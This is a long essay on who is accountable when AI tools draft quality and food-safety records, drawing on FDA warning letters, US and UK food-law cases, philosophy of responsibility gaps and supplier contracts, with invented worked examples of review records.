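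Software can record which pages a reviewer opened and for how long, but a page may stay open while the reviewer is away, and reviewers who know they are being tracked can click through pages without reading them. Corrections are better evidence of review, since it's hard to correct a mixing time without finding the right one. But a good draft may need no corrections, so an unchanged draft could mean either a careful review or none. Only tests with planted errors are likely to show which.

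A company can at least make the signature's meaning more specific. Part 11 lists its four signature meanings only as examples, so a drug maker could replace "approval" with "I compared this summary with the full batch record and approve release". Some people would sign that without making the comparison, but others would hesitate, and an investigator would have a definite statement to check.

### What to record about an AI-assisted decision

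A useful record would let someone who wasn't there follow the decision from the evidence to the signature. It would identify the tool and its version, and include the input and sources, the AI draft, the reviewer's changes and reasons, the decision, and the signature. No rule in force requires all of these together.

| Item | Part 11 and the 2011 Annex 11 | The 2025 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and version | Validate the system; no version needed on each decision | Identify the system that performed a task |
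| Input and sources | Keep the records that GMP requires | Treat all data behind a quality decision as raw data |
| AI draft | No specific rule | Record what influenced the decision |
| Changes and reasons | Log changes; Annex 11 also asks for reasons | Log old and new values and ask for a reason |
| Decision and signature | Show who signed and when; Part 11 also requires the meaning | Show the name, time and meaning, and the signer's role where applicable |

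Practitioners would go further than current rules. Drapeau proposes that companies qualify reviewers for one version of a tool. If a company does this, recording the tool's version with each decision would let an inspector check whether the reviewer had qualified for the version that wrote the draft.

Keeping the AI's draft itself is sensible because the same prompt may not reproduce it, and the supplier may have withdrawn that model version by the time anyone asks. Under draft Chapter 4, a drug maker would keep batch records for at least five years after the QP's certification, or one year after the batch expires if that is later. Few model versions are likely to remain available that long.

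Text copied from a chatbot needs a note of its source. The quality system's audit trail begins when somebody pastes the text in, so it attributes all of the text to that person. Without the note, a later investigator will not know that a model wrote it.

The salad plant's undecided tubs, which contain pepper that nobody had heat-treated, provide an example. The names and numbers are invented.

| Item | Entry |
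|---|---|
| Lot and question | Chicken salad, lot 1203, 640 tubs, on hold since 10:15 on 3 December 2026. Can it ship? |
| Tool and version | Quality assistant, version 3.2 |
| Input and sources | Given to the tool: production record and the pepper supplier's certificate with one negative *Salmonella* test. Read by the reviewer only: the pepper specification |
| AI draft | Release, because the pepper tested negative. Full text attached |
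| Changes and reasons | Changed "release" to "reject". The specification lists no heat treatment, the plant does not heat the salad, and one negative sample cannot show that the pepper is safe |
| Decision | Destroy all 640 tubs. Identify every shipped lot containing this pepper today and assess whether to recall it |
| Signature | A. Novak, PCQI, 14:40 on 3 December 2026. Meaning: "I read the sources listed and made this decision" |

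The third row shows that the draft was wrong because the tool never had the specification. The next draft about pepper will have the same problem unless somebody gives the tool that document. Novak signs because this plant has the PCQI decide on held lots, although the owner or operator signs the food safety plan.

Part 11 would not normally apply to this record, and a small plant could keep it on paper. Novak had to write only the reasons and the decision, and software could fill in most of the rest.

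### More paperwork, and perhaps no more thought

Quality departments already produce a lot of paperwork, and another form could take time away from reading the evidence. EMA's (2026) notes from a February meeting with industry call for avoiding administrative burden that could hinder responsible innovation. *Draft revision of Eudralex Volume 4 Chapter 1*, a post on a blog about quality work, urges companies to value "causal specificity over exhaustive documentation" in their investigations. One sentence identifying a damp timer as the reason a mixer stopped is more useful than a five-page report that never establishes the cause.

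AI makes the objection stronger, because a reviewer can ask the tool to fill in the box meant for the reviewer's own reasons. The text may be more fluent than anything the reviewer would have written, but it would record no human judgment.

A company can reduce the record-keeping work by having software capture the version, sources and times, and by asking people to write only what they changed and why. It can also match the record to the risk. A rejected lot or a disputed root cause should have the full record, while a training summary may need only a name and a date. The 2011 Annex 11 already bases the decision on whether a system should have an audit trail on a risk assessment.

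The extra detail is most useful when a tool turns out to be faulty. Suppose a drug maker releases 400 batches a year and learns that one version of its summary tool, in use for six weeks, left out handwritten notes. If staff recorded the version with each decision, they can go back to the roughly 46 affected batches. Otherwise, they may have to recheck all 400 or guess from the dates.

The form cannot ensure that reviewers think about each decision, but it can make it easier to notice when they don't. If 50 consecutive entries give the reason as "reviewed, no issues", a supervisor has grounds to read the full records for a few of those batches.

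## Penalties for firms and individuals

No US law penalises a company simply for using AI to write a procedure. *Won't Get Fooled Again*, a bulletin from the law firm AGG, points out that when the drafting goes wrong, the FDA has to cite whichever ordinary rule the company broke. The clearest example so far is the FDA's warning letter to Purolea Cosmetics Lab, a company in Livonia, Michigan, that made homeopathic drugs, including some for shingles and genital herpes.

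### The Purolea letter

FDA investigators visited the plant from 28 to 30 October 2025. According to FDA's letter of 2 April, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), the firm told them it used AI agents to help it comply with the agency's rules. It had used AI to create its drug specifications, procedures and master production or control records (the standing instructions for making each product).

The FDA accepts AI "as an aid in document creation", but the firm had not made sure that the documents were accurate and complied with GMP. The agency called this a violation of 21 CFR 211.22(c), under which the quality unit approves procedures and specifications.

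Purolea had also sold drugs without process validation, which is documented evidence that a process reliably makes what it should. For the drink powder, validation would include sampling several batches from different parts of the mixer to show that 20 minutes of mixing is long enough. According to the FDA's letter, when investigators raised the omission, the firm replied that it had not known about the requirement because its AI agent "never told" it.

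The FDA cited 21 CFR 211.100, on written procedures for production and process control, for this. The rule does not contain the words "process validation", but the FDA derives that requirement from the rule's general requirement for procedures that ensure a drug's identity, strength, quality and purity. Someone who asks a chatbot to write a procedure that satisfies 211.100 could easily get a tidy one that doesn't mention validation, which a person trained in GMP would know to ask about.

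By the time of the letter, Purolea had stopped making drugs. If it starts again and uses AI for GMP work, an authorised human representative of its quality unit must review and clear "any output or recommendations from an AI agent". Read literally, this would include every rejection of a cracked vial by an AI camera. The FDA's examples are the development of procedures and specifications, so it probably meant documents and advice. The condition is addressed only to Purolea, and a warning letter does not create a new rule, although it shows other firms how the agency interprets existing ones.

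### How far AI was the cause

Most of the letter covers other problems. The investigator found insects, filth, leaves and clutter in several areas, and a loading door that opened the manufacturing area directly to the outdoors. Purolea released finished products without testing them for microbes. It did not adequately test its ingredients, including some at risk of a contaminant that has killed people elsewhere, and it relied on suppliers' certificates without checking that they were reliable. Its quality unit did not ensure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. The FDA also considered the shingles and herpes products unapproved new drugs.

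The leaves on the floor and the unreviewed batch records were human failures. Responsibility for the missing tests is harder to assign. If the AI-written specifications left out microbial limits, the tool contributed to the violation that the FDA listed first, but the letter does not describe what the specifications contained.

*FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes Kalie Richardson, an attorney who thinks the agency objected to the lack of review rather than to AI drafting. In her reading, nobody at Purolea knew enough about GMP to notice when the AI was wrong. She suspects the firm used an ordinary commercial chatbot, and would prefer manufacturers to use closed systems whose source material they know. A closed system might have produced better documents, but it would not have given Purolea anyone able to judge them.

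The firm would probably have been in trouble even without AI, but the tool may have made the trouble harder to see from inside. A company that knows little about good manufacturing practice (GMP) used to have few written procedures, or bad ones, and the gap was obvious. Now it can use AI to produce a full set in an afternoon.

### Why "the AI never told us" is no excuse

In its reply, Purolea blamed software for its ignorance of the law. GMP rules leave almost no room for that defence because they apply regardless of what the manufacturer knew. Purolea's methods did not conform to GMP, so its drugs were legally adulterated, whoever was at fault. Morgan Lewis, another law firm, also concludes in *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) that reliance on AI is no defence to a regulatory violation.

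If the rule let a chatbot's wrong answer excuse a violation, the firms with the least knowledge and the worst tools would have the best defence, and customers would bear the risk. The rule may still seem harsh on a small business that honestly tried to find out what it had to do. US courts sometimes protect people who relied on a government official's mistaken statement that their conduct was legal, but a chatbot has no authority to speak for the FDA.

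In *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026), DLA Piper interprets the letter as treating failure to review AI output as a GMP violation in itself. The firm advises drug makers to write down how, when and where staff should document that review. The consultant Asa Waldstein goes a little further in NutraIngredients' *FDA warning letter surrounding herpes products underscores potential misuse of AI* (2026). He expects auditors to scrutinize important AI-made documents unless a person has justified and signed them. He also wants staff to be able to defend what each document requires and why, which Purolea's staff could not have done for validation.

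### Other enforcement that mentions AI

NutraIngredients, a trade publication, reported that Purolea's was the fourth FDA warning letter to mention AI, but did not name the other three. Two earlier letters that mention AI have little to do with quality work. FDA's *Exer Labs, Inc* (2025) concerned software that the company promoted for diagnosing muscle, joint and nerve disorders, and FDA's *SeniorLife Technologies, Inc* (2025) concerned an app that offered to "pre-diagnose" conditions including Alzheimer's. In both cases the FDA objected that the company was selling its AI product as a medical device without authorisation. Both companies also lacked basic procedures for complaints and CAPA, but the agency did not blame AI for that. Morgan Lewis calls Purolea's the first letter about AI as a compliance tool.

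*The Prevalence of AI in FDA Correspondence* (2026), by Global Key Solutions, a company that sells regulatory data, found five documents that mentioned AI, but its search covered inspection reports as well as warning letters. In each, the mention of AI was one of eight or nine observations, and the others included more serious and familiar violations. The search ended in April 2026 and looked for the phrase "artificial intelligence", so it would have missed a letter that mentioned only ChatGPT.

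These counts do not reliably show how many companies have unreviewed AI documents. The FDA's account of Purolea's AI use is based on what the firm told investigators. No rule in force required Purolea to name the tool in its specifications, and a company that does not disclose the tool may be cited for the same defects without any mention of AI.

FDA's *Flax More Corporation* (2026), a May letter to a supplement maker, lists defects that careless drafting can produce. A specification sheet did not cover everything claimed on the product's label, and a master manufacturing record omitted the expected yield. The firm had told FDA that it had written specifications for all its finished products, but it sent them for only one. FDA cited the incomplete record under 21 CFR 111.210, and the citation would have been the same whether an employee or a chatbot had left out the yield.

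Dean Cirotta, head of EAS Consulting Group, argues in the *Associate Member Spotlight* of CRN, a supplement trade association, that Purolea's lesson also applies to supplement makers. That follows from Part 111, which requires quality control personnel to approve the same kinds of document. No published case seems to exist yet of a regulator penalising a food plant over a hazard analysis written by AI.

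A warning letter carries no fine. Purolea had 15 working days to reply, and the FDA warned that it might seize products, seek an injunction, withhold drug approvals or refuse export certificates. *Consent decree bans distributor from operating because of rodent infestation, other filth* (Beach, 2026) reports a recent example of the next step in food. A consent decree, a court order that the parties have agreed to, barred Gold Star Distribution in Minnesota from distributing food because of persistent rodent and pest infestations. These civil remedies mainly stop a business from causing more harm.

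### Dotterweich and Park

The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act also makes it a crime to ship adulterated or misbranded food or drugs across state lines. A first offence is normally a misdemeanour, punishable by up to a year in prison, and the prosecutor need not show that the defendant knew anything was wrong. The offence becomes a felony, usually punishable by up to three years, if the defendant has an earlier conviction under the Act or intended to defraud or mislead.

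The Supreme Court applied the misdemeanour to an individual manager in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943). Joseph Dotterweich ran the Buffalo Pharmacal Company, which bought drugs from manufacturers and repacked them under its own label. The company shipped some drugs that were misbranded or adulterated. A jury convicted Dotterweich but could not agree on a verdict for the company, and no evidence showed that he had known about the shipments.

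The Court upheld his conviction by five votes to four. Justice Frankfurter reasoned that somebody has to bear the risk of a bad drug, and that Congress had preferred to place it on those with a "responsible share" in the shipment rather than on a helpless public. Those people could at least find out about the danger. He declined to define who has such a share and left that to prosecutors, judges and juries. Justice Murphy objected in dissent that guilt is personal and that Congress had not clearly made company officers liable.

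*United States v. Park* (1975) made the test more definite. John Park was president of Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the FDA wrote to him about insanitary conditions at Acme's Philadelphia warehouse. The agency then found rodents in the Baltimore warehouse and wrote to him again. It found rodent-contaminated food there at a second inspection in March 1972. Park had asked his staff about the problem, and they told him a divisional vice president was dealing with it. He testified that he did not think he could have done anything more constructive.

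The jury convicted him on five counts, and the fine was $250 in total. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction six to three. It held that an officer is guilty if their position gave them the responsibility and authority to prevent the violation or correct it promptly, and they did not. The officer need not have taken part in the violation or known of it. Officers must be highly vigilant, but one who was powerless to prevent or correct the violation has a defence.

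Park's reliance on his staff was not unreasonable at first, since a company president cannot personally handle rodent control in Baltimore. The earlier trouble in Philadelphia made that reliance harder to justify. The Court considered evidence of it relevant because it had put Park on notice that he could not count on his system of delegation. A company that keeps using a summary tool after finding serious omissions in its summaries would be in a similar position.

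### DeCoster and the argument about fault

Park paid $250, but the penalties were much heavier in *United States v. DeCoster*, which a federal appeals court decided in 2016. Jack DeCoster owned Quality Egg, an Iowa producer, and his son Peter was its chief operating officer. *Salmonella* in the company's eggs made an estimated 56,000 people ill in 2010. Both men pleaded guilty to misdemeanours, and the government accepted that it had found no evidence they knew the eggs were contaminated. The judge fined each man $100,000 and sentenced him to three months in prison.

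They appealed, arguing that the Constitution did not allow prison for an offence that required no guilty mind. The court upheld the sentences by two votes to one. The majority judges did not treat the DeCosters as blameless, because tests on the farms and hens had come back positive for years, and before July 2010 the company had neither tested its eggs nor diverted them from the market. Judge Gruender, who voted to uphold, wrote separately that *Park* requires at least negligence and that the DeCosters had been negligent. Judge Beam, dissenting, thought prison required proof of a guiltier state of mind. In 2017 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

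Since 1943, critics of the doctrine have made much the same argument, that a criminal conviction carries a stigma that a civil order does not, and that people should not go to prison for what their subordinates did without their knowledge. The three dissenters in *Park* accepted that negligence could be enough, but thought the jury had not been clearly told to look for it. The argument for the doctrine is that executives who can escape liability by not knowing about a problem have a reason not to ask. The DeCoster facts fit that argument well, since the positive results were available to anyone who wanted to act on them. Gruender's version, which requires that the officer was careless, seems the most defensible, though other courts do not have to adopt it.

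Prosecutors use the doctrine sparingly. Under the FDA's internal criteria, staff should consider, among other things, whether the violation could harm the public, how obvious it was, and whether the company had ignored earlier warnings. Under a presidential order of May 2025, strict-liability offences are generally disfavoured and agencies should consider civil enforcement instead. The misdemeanour is still in the statute, but prosecution would be very unlikely for an isolated mistake over one batch of drink powder that hurt nobody.

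Approval from someone else may not help a defendant much either. In 2011, cantaloupes from Eric and Ryan Jensen's Colorado farm caused a *Listeria* outbreak that killed at least 33 people. An outside auditor had rated their packing operation "superior" shortly beforehand. The brothers pleaded guilty to misdemeanours in 2013 and received probation and home detention. The audit did not prevent the charges, but because the brothers pleaded guilty, no court ruled on how much it should count in their favour.

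### Peanut Corporation of America

The longest prison sentences in US food cases came from deliberate conduct. Peanut products from the Peanut Corporation of America's plant in Blakely, Georgia, caused a *Salmonella* outbreak in 2008 and 2009, with more than 700 reported illnesses and nine deaths. The company had shipped products that tested positive and given customers certificates with negative results that were not from the lots they were buying.

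In 2014 a jury convicted the owner, Stewart Parnell, and his brother Michael, a food broker, of conspiracy, fraud and shipping adulterated food with intent to defraud. The judge sentenced Stewart to 28 years in prison and Michael to 20. Both terms far exceeded the three-year maximum for a food felony because most of the possible prison time came from the fraud charges.

The jury convicted Mary Wilkerson, the plant's quality assurance manager, of obstruction of justice for what she had told FDA investigators during the outbreak. She had also worked at the plant as receptionist and office manager. She was sentenced to five years in prison. Her case is evidence that quality managers can go to prison for misleading investigators. It is sometimes cited as a warning that they can go to prison for bad food, but it is weaker evidence for that.

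A language model can produce a convincing fake certificate in seconds. A quality manager who asks it for a certificate with a negative result, knowing that no laboratory tested the lot, is committing the same kind of fraud. A manager who forwards an invented certificate believing it is real has made a serious mistake, but lacks the intent that a fraud charge requires.

### The due diligence defence in the UK

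British food law also starts from strict liability, but section 21 of the Food Safety Act 1990 provides a defence. To use it, a person charged with an offence such as selling unsafe food must prove, on the balance of probabilities, that they took all reasonable precautions and exercised all due diligence to avoid committing it. Supplements count as food for this purpose.

Precautions are the system a company sets up, and diligence is making sure it works. A written procedure requiring reviewers to open the full batch record would be a precaution. If nobody ever checked whether they did, the company would struggle to show diligence. The planted-error test and the comparison of risk ratings by site would be useful evidence here, whereas an American company could offer them mainly to avoid prosecution or reduce a sentence.

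*Tesco Supermarkets v Nattrass*, which the House of Lords decided in 1971 under a consumer law with a similar defence, closely resembles the case of the unread summary. A Tesco shop advertised washing powder at a reduced price but had run out of the cheaper packs. The shop manager, who was supposed to check the shelves, had not done so properly but marked his daily return to show that all the special offers were in order. The court quashed Tesco's conviction because it accepted that the company had a good system and that the fault was the manager's.

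A company can avoid conviction by showing that an employee's failure caused the offence despite a sound system. Section 20 of the 1990 Act allows the authorities to prosecute the person whose "act or default" caused the offence, and that person can try to prove their own due diligence. A defendant who blames somebody else must normally notify the prosecutor in advance and help to identify that person. A defendant cannot name a chatbot, because it is not a person, but might name the company that supplied it.

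### The manager who did not read the record

No court in either country appears to have decided a case about a manager who approved an AI draft without reading it, so the analysis below is inferred from the older cases. It assumes that the drink plant's manager released the tubs based on the one-page summary and that the vitamin D was badly mixed.

| What the manager did | US misdemeanour under *Park* | US fraud or obstruction | UK due diligence defence |
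|---|---|---|---|
| Approved the summary without opening the record | Exposed, because the manager had the authority to hold the batch | No, without intent to deceive | Very likely fails |
| Read the record, had tubs tested, and still judged wrongly | Possible in law, but an unlikely prosecution | No | Good chance |
| Relied on a well-tested tool that left out the mixer | Possible in law, weaker if the court requires negligence | No | Depends on the tests and on what the procedure required |
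| Skipped the record, then told an inspector they had read it | Exposed | Yes, for the lie | Very likely fails |

Under *Park*, the manager in the top row has little defence. The record was available, and reading 150 pages is tedious but not impossible. If the powder is a drug, the case does not depend on the vitamin D, because shipping the powder without the review that GMP requires makes it adulterated. The misdemeanour could in principle apply to a batch that harmed nobody. For an ordinary food, the prosecutor would have to show more about the powder itself or the conditions in which the plant made it.

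Gruender's negligence test would give the same answer, because the summary mentioned that the mixer had stopped early, and a careful manager would have checked how that affected the vitamin D. The third row is harder to judge. A manager who had passed a planted-error test, followed a sampling procedure and had no reason to suspect an omission was arguably not careless. A manager who trusted the same tool only because it had always seemed fine was probably careless.

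A manager without real power over the batch has a better defence. If the sales director overruled the manager's rejection, a dated record of the manager's objection would be strong evidence that the manager had tried to stop the release. Under *Park*, responsibility would then lie with the people who had the authority to stop it, including an executive who had cut the time for each review to ten minutes.

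The Peanut Corporation convictions involved intent to defraud, so they are mostly irrelevant to a manager who failed to read a record because they were lazy or rushed. They could be more relevant in two cases. A manager who strongly suspects that the record contains bad news and avoids reading it for that reason may count as having known, under a doctrine called wilful blindness. A manager who falsely tells an inspector that they read every page, or adds a note afterwards to make it look that way, risks a charge for the falsehood even if the powder was harmless.

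A more specific signature can increase the signer's legal risk. A manager who signs that they compared the summary with the full record, without having done so, has put a false statement in a GMP record. If they knew it was false and meant to mislead an inspector, the signature could be evidence of a crime. Companies that adopt such wording should give reviewers enough time to do the comparison.

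## The share of employers and software suppliers

A manager who approves a batch without opening its record has little defence, but sometimes the company has made reading it impossible. Suppose the drink plant's manager used to review two or three records a day, at roughly three hours each. The company then buys the summary tool and raises the quota to 20. That leaves 24 minutes per record in an eight-hour day, while reading all 20 in full would take about 60 hours. Whoever set the quota decided that the records would not be read in full, even though the manager still has to sign every release.

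The most serious objection to the principle that AI may assist the accountable person but not replace them is that this person can be left to take the blame for errors they had no time, information or authority to catch. This can happen even when a company follows the principle exactly and a qualified human approves every batch.

### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) argues that the human nearest to an automated system can end up absorbing the blame when the system fails, protecting the system's reputation. The title refers to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the people inside.

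One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge for the water, and the operators wrongly concluded from indirect readings that there was too much, so they shut off the emergency pumps. More than a third of the reactor core melted. Early news reports blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made mistakes, but the plant's managers had ignored a recurring blockage for weeks, and the designers had left out the gauge.

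Her other main case is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected, leaving control to pilots who had spent most of their flying hours monitoring computers. One of them raised the aircraft's nose when he needed to lower it. Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. Computers now do most of the flying, but Elish writes that "responsibility has not scaled accordingly". US rules still make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft, as they have for decades.

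The quality manager is in much the same position if the company supplies a one-page summary and a quota of 20, then judges the manager as if they had read 150 pages. After a bad release, the company may blame the manager in its own deviation report, giving the cause as "reviewer failed to detect error" and the CAPA as "retrain reviewer". This leaves the tool and the quota unchanged, so the next manager will probably make the same mistake.

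Elish relies on a handful of famous accidents and writes about public blame, mostly in American news coverage, rather than legal liability. She also gives a counterexample from the 1980s, when a radiation machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated no dose. The technicians could not have known, and the blame went to the manufacturer. A manager whose summary left out the mixer without warning might have a weaker claim to the same treatment, because the technicians had nothing else to check and the manager had the full record, at least in principle.

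### The responsibility gap

Elish worries that the wrong person gets the blame. Fifteen years earlier, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias worried that nobody could fairly be blamed at all. He starts from the idea that people are responsible only for what they can control, which requires them to know the relevant facts and be free to choose between alternatives.

The maker of an ordinary product passes control to the user through the instructions, even when these are unwritten. Someone who burns down their house with a candle is responsible, because everyone knows what candles do, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes. Matthias thought machines that learn while in use would break this arrangement. He imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The manufacturer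 could not have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings, and the building's operator had not told the lift to keep anyone waiting.

A tool that summarises batch records is only partly comparable to the lift. It has some of the same unpredictability, since no manual can list everything it might leave out. But many quality tools do not learn during use, and they usually change because a supplier chose to update them. The summary also has no effect until the manager signs, whereas the lift moves by itself.

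Under quality rules, a human expert verifies each result and takes responsibility for it. Matthias dismissed this solution in a footnote to his discussion of software that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a specialist. He wrote that if every machine could have an expert controlling it, "nobody would need the machine in the first place".

Christian Ararat (2024), a quality director, describes the same problem in food in *Is AI 'Food Safe?'*. He asked ChatGPT for a hazard analysis of nuts and knew the answer was accurate because he had done many himself. Without that experience, he would have had to trust it or redo the whole analysis, "thus defeating the purpose". This is a little too pessimistic, because checking is often quicker than writing. A reviewer can confirm a mixing time in a minute if the summary links to the right page, but confirming that the summary has left nothing out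 takes as long as reading the record. A company therefore can't have both a complete check and a 24-minute review.

Later philosophers have split the gap into several kinds. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) summarises a version by Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, in which there may be nobody to blame, nobody who can explain why something happened, or nobody able to prevent it. Requiring a signature guarantees there is somebody to blame. The overloaded manager still can't explain why four minutes of mixing did not matter, and had no real chance of stopping the batch.

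### The power to refuse

A duty to decide also gives the person who holds it some power. A medicine made in the EU needs a QP's certificate before it goes on sale, so a sales director who wants a batch out today has to persuade the QP. Without that rule, the director could ship the batch over the QP's objections. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) similarly distinguishes accountable people, who need both discretion and something to lose, from people in a moral crumple zone, who have something to lose but no discretion.

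Elish thinks it is reasonable to hold humans accountable, since society cannot usefully hold a machine to account. If the manager no longer had to sign, the summary would be no more complete, and nobody would have the job of asking about the mixer.

But this reply works only if the person can refuse without being penalized. Holding a batch costs money the same day and everybody notices, while a wrongful release may never be discovered. A manager who holds three batches a week for lack of time to read the records will soon be criticized for it, but probably wouldn't be for approving them unread. In the United States, federal law has barred food companies since 2011 from punishing an employee for refusing to take part in something the employee reasonably believes violates the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. That provision does not cover employees of drug makers.

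*Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (2026) points out that someone may have authority but little information, or be accountable for a process they cannot change. Both are true of the manager with a quota of 20. It would be fair to blame that manager for signing without objecting, but it would be fairer to ask first what the employer had provided.

### What the employer owes

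An accountable person needs at least five things from an employer. The rules on medicines require most of them in some form, and the rules on food require fewer.

| What the employer should provide | Rules for medicines | Rules for food and supplements |
|---|---|---|
| Authority to stop a release | US rule 211.22 gives the quality unit authority to reject; EU law requires a QP's certificate | Part 111 lets supplement quality staff reject a batch; general food rules give no individual that power |
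| Enough time | US rule 211.25 requires enough qualified staff; the EU GMP guide warns against overloading one person to the point of risking quality | EU Regulation 852/2004 requires management to provide sufficient resources |
| Training | US rule 211.25 and the EU GMP guide require initial and continuing training | US Part 117 makes management responsible for having qualified staff |
| Independence from production | The EU GMP guide requires the heads of production and quality control to be independent of each other | Part 111 requires supplement staff to keep quality duties separate from their other work |
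| Access to source data | US rule 211.22 gives the quality unit authority to review production records | US Part 117 requires a PCQI to do or oversee the review of certain records |

For the manager's authority to work in practice, the manager should be able to block a batch in the warehouse software without asking anyone. In a food plant, a director may lawfully overrule the hold but should have to sign for doing so.

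Review time is the hardest to secure because none of these rules sets a minimum per record. If reviewers need 40 minutes per record to pass a test with planted errors, they can review 12 records in an eight-hour day, not 20. The tool would still save much of the three hours per record, but less than the company had hoped.

Ararat asks how someone without a background in computer science can validate and challenge AI. A quality manager shouldn't have to do it alone. The company can have someone who understands software test the AI, then give the manager the results in terms useful for the job, such as "misses about one handwritten note in twelve". The manager would then know to check the margins for handwritten notes, which they wouldn't learn from general training on AI risk.

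The rules on independence cover reporting lines and duties, but not pay or output targets. A manager whose bonus depends on tonnes shipped has a reason to accept "no impact on product", even if they do not report to the head of production. Counting how many AI drafts each reviewer clears in an hour creates a production target inside the quality department.

For access to source data, the manager needs the original record, the laboratory results and the mixer's log, not just a link in the summary, and must be able to go and look at the mixer. At the salad plant, the key fact was in a pepper specification that purchasing had received by email. If the company's systems don't give the person who signs access to such documents, that person is vouching for evidence they never had.

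Willette Crawford, a consultant, told IFT that responsibility sits with the organisation. After a failure, she would look beyond the model's error and ask whether the company had properly designed, validated and overseen the system. The employer decides all of these things, usually long before the manager sees a draft.

### The UK Science Council's study

The same concern about who answers for AI recurs throughout *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Food Safety and Authenticity* (2025). This study by the Science Council, a committee of experts that advises the UK's Food Standards Agency (FSA), was the agency's first formal examination of AI in the food system.

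Much of it rests on a one-day workshop in London on 9 June 2025, described in the FSA Science Council's account of its methods. The 43 participants came from food businesses, regulators, certification bodies, universities and technology companies. They worked in groups on four hypothetical cases, each joining two 75-minute discussions. A rule barred anyone from attributing remarks to a speaker. Afterwards, participants could send in the three issues they thought most important.

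In the first case, a manufacturer uses AI to assess the safety, allergens and labelling of a new product. Participants feared that convincing answers would give staff a false sense of security. They thought AI could help a well-run business improve its controls, but that a badly run one could use it to produce impressive plans that nobody there understood. Purolea, which the FDA inspected four months after the workshop, was a fair example of such a badly run business.

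The next case concerned software that assembles evidence for a certification audit. One participant pointed out that AI may accept falsified records as genuine, whereas a human auditor might notice that entries from two shifts are in the same pen. Others saw an advantage in AI because software can read all the records, while an auditor reads only a small selection. Participants also noted that two auditors can look at the same factory and reach different conclusions.

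The case on abattoirs imagined cameras that look for signs of disease in carcasses. Participants wanted trials of six months or more, with human inspectors reviewing the AI's decisions, so that rare diseases would have time to turn up. They also warned of "automation creep", in which a system gradually takes over decisions that nobody formally gave it. The quota of 20 records would be an example. (The fourth case, on import documents at ports, has less to do with decisions inside a factory.)

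The FSA Science Council says the Food Safety Act 1990 places responsibility on the human decisions of a food business's employees and directors, and that this responsibility "cannot be transferred to an algorithm". The council wants humans to make all safety-critical decisions. It also wants businesses to name the people who are responsible for each safety process, make sure they are competent, and keep logs that separate AI output from human decisions. It found no current need for new food safety law, but said that could change as AI use grows.

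The study took no measurements and used invented cases. Participants included staff of Amazon Web Services and Google Cloud, and the project's chair declared that he is a director of two companies that use AI. Its conclusion about the law is still plausible as it applies to businesses, because a food company that sells unsafe food has to answer for it whatever software it used. The council is less helpful to the people it wants businesses to name, because none of its six recommendations covers how much time or authority they should have.

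### What a contract can and cannot do

The council says suppliers are responsible, in partnership with the food business, for providing tools that are fit for purpose and validated on real business data. But it also says that legal responsibility for compliance cannot shift away from the food business.

A contract binds the companies that sign it, and the regulator isn't one of them. If the drink plant's contract made the supplier "responsible for GMP compliance", the FDA would still cite the plant, because the law places the duty on the company that makes the product. The plant could then try to recover its losses from the supplier as a separate matter.

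For medicines in the EU, the 2011 version of Annex 11 requires manufacturers to have a formal agreement with any outside company that provides or maintains a computer system used for GMP work. The agreement must clearly state that company's responsibilities. The manufacturer must also be able to show inspectors information about the supplier's quality system and audits.

A useful contract for an AI tool would secure four things:

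- **Notice of changes.** The supplier tells the plant before it changes the model, its hidden instructions or the documents it searches, and keeps the old version running long enough for the plant to test the new one.
- **Test evidence.** The supplier shows how the tool performed on records like the plant's own, with dangerous omissions counted separately from spelling mistakes, and states what the tool is not meant to do.
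- **Audit rights.** The plant, or an auditor acting for it, can examine how the supplier tests and updates the tool.
- **An indemnity.** This is a promise to reimburse specified losses, such as the cost of a recall if the tool fails in a way the contract describes.

Each of these has limits. Many suppliers rent their language model from a larger developer and can't grant a right to audit a company they don't control, but they can promise to pass on the developer's notices. Indemnities are usually capped. If a tool costs €30,000 a year and the supplier's liability stops at one year's fees, the plant will pay €870,000 of a €900,000 recall. An indemnity also can't keep someone out of prison or restore a QP's standing.

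A supplier has fair reasons to resist. It cannot see whether the plant uploaded the right recipe or whether anyone read the output, and it would be reckless to accept unlimited liability for a cheap tool used in ways it never intended. But some suppliers want to sell the time saving without accepting any of the risk. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which compares AI failures with earlier industrial disasters, describes providers disclaiming downstream harm while "human-in-the-loop" shifts liability to users. A supplier may, for example, advertise a plan in minutes and then rely on a clause requiring expert review of every line.

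Large drug makers can negotiate over such clauses, but a bakery with 12 employees usually accepts the standard terms. The FSA Science Council recommends an industry code of practice and shared standards for testing. These would probably help the bakery more than advice about contracts, since it could choose a tool that meets the code. Until such a code exists, a small business that can't get notice of changes to a tool should use it only for work where a bad update would do little harm.

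Matthias now also sees the problem as one of corporate power. He told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple. The EU has taken a step in that direction, though not mainly to benefit factories.

### Software as a product in EU law

The European Union's Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces 1985 rules under which people can claim for harm from a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. The new version expressly includes software. Pliauskaite's *EU Product Liability Directive Reform* (2024) says this covers AI systems and software sold as an online service. DataGuidance's *EU* notes that the directive treats an AI developer as a manufacturer.

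The new rules cover products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary. The 1985 rules still apply to older products. If a supplier substantially modifies an existing tool through an update after that date, the modified version counts as newly placed on the market.

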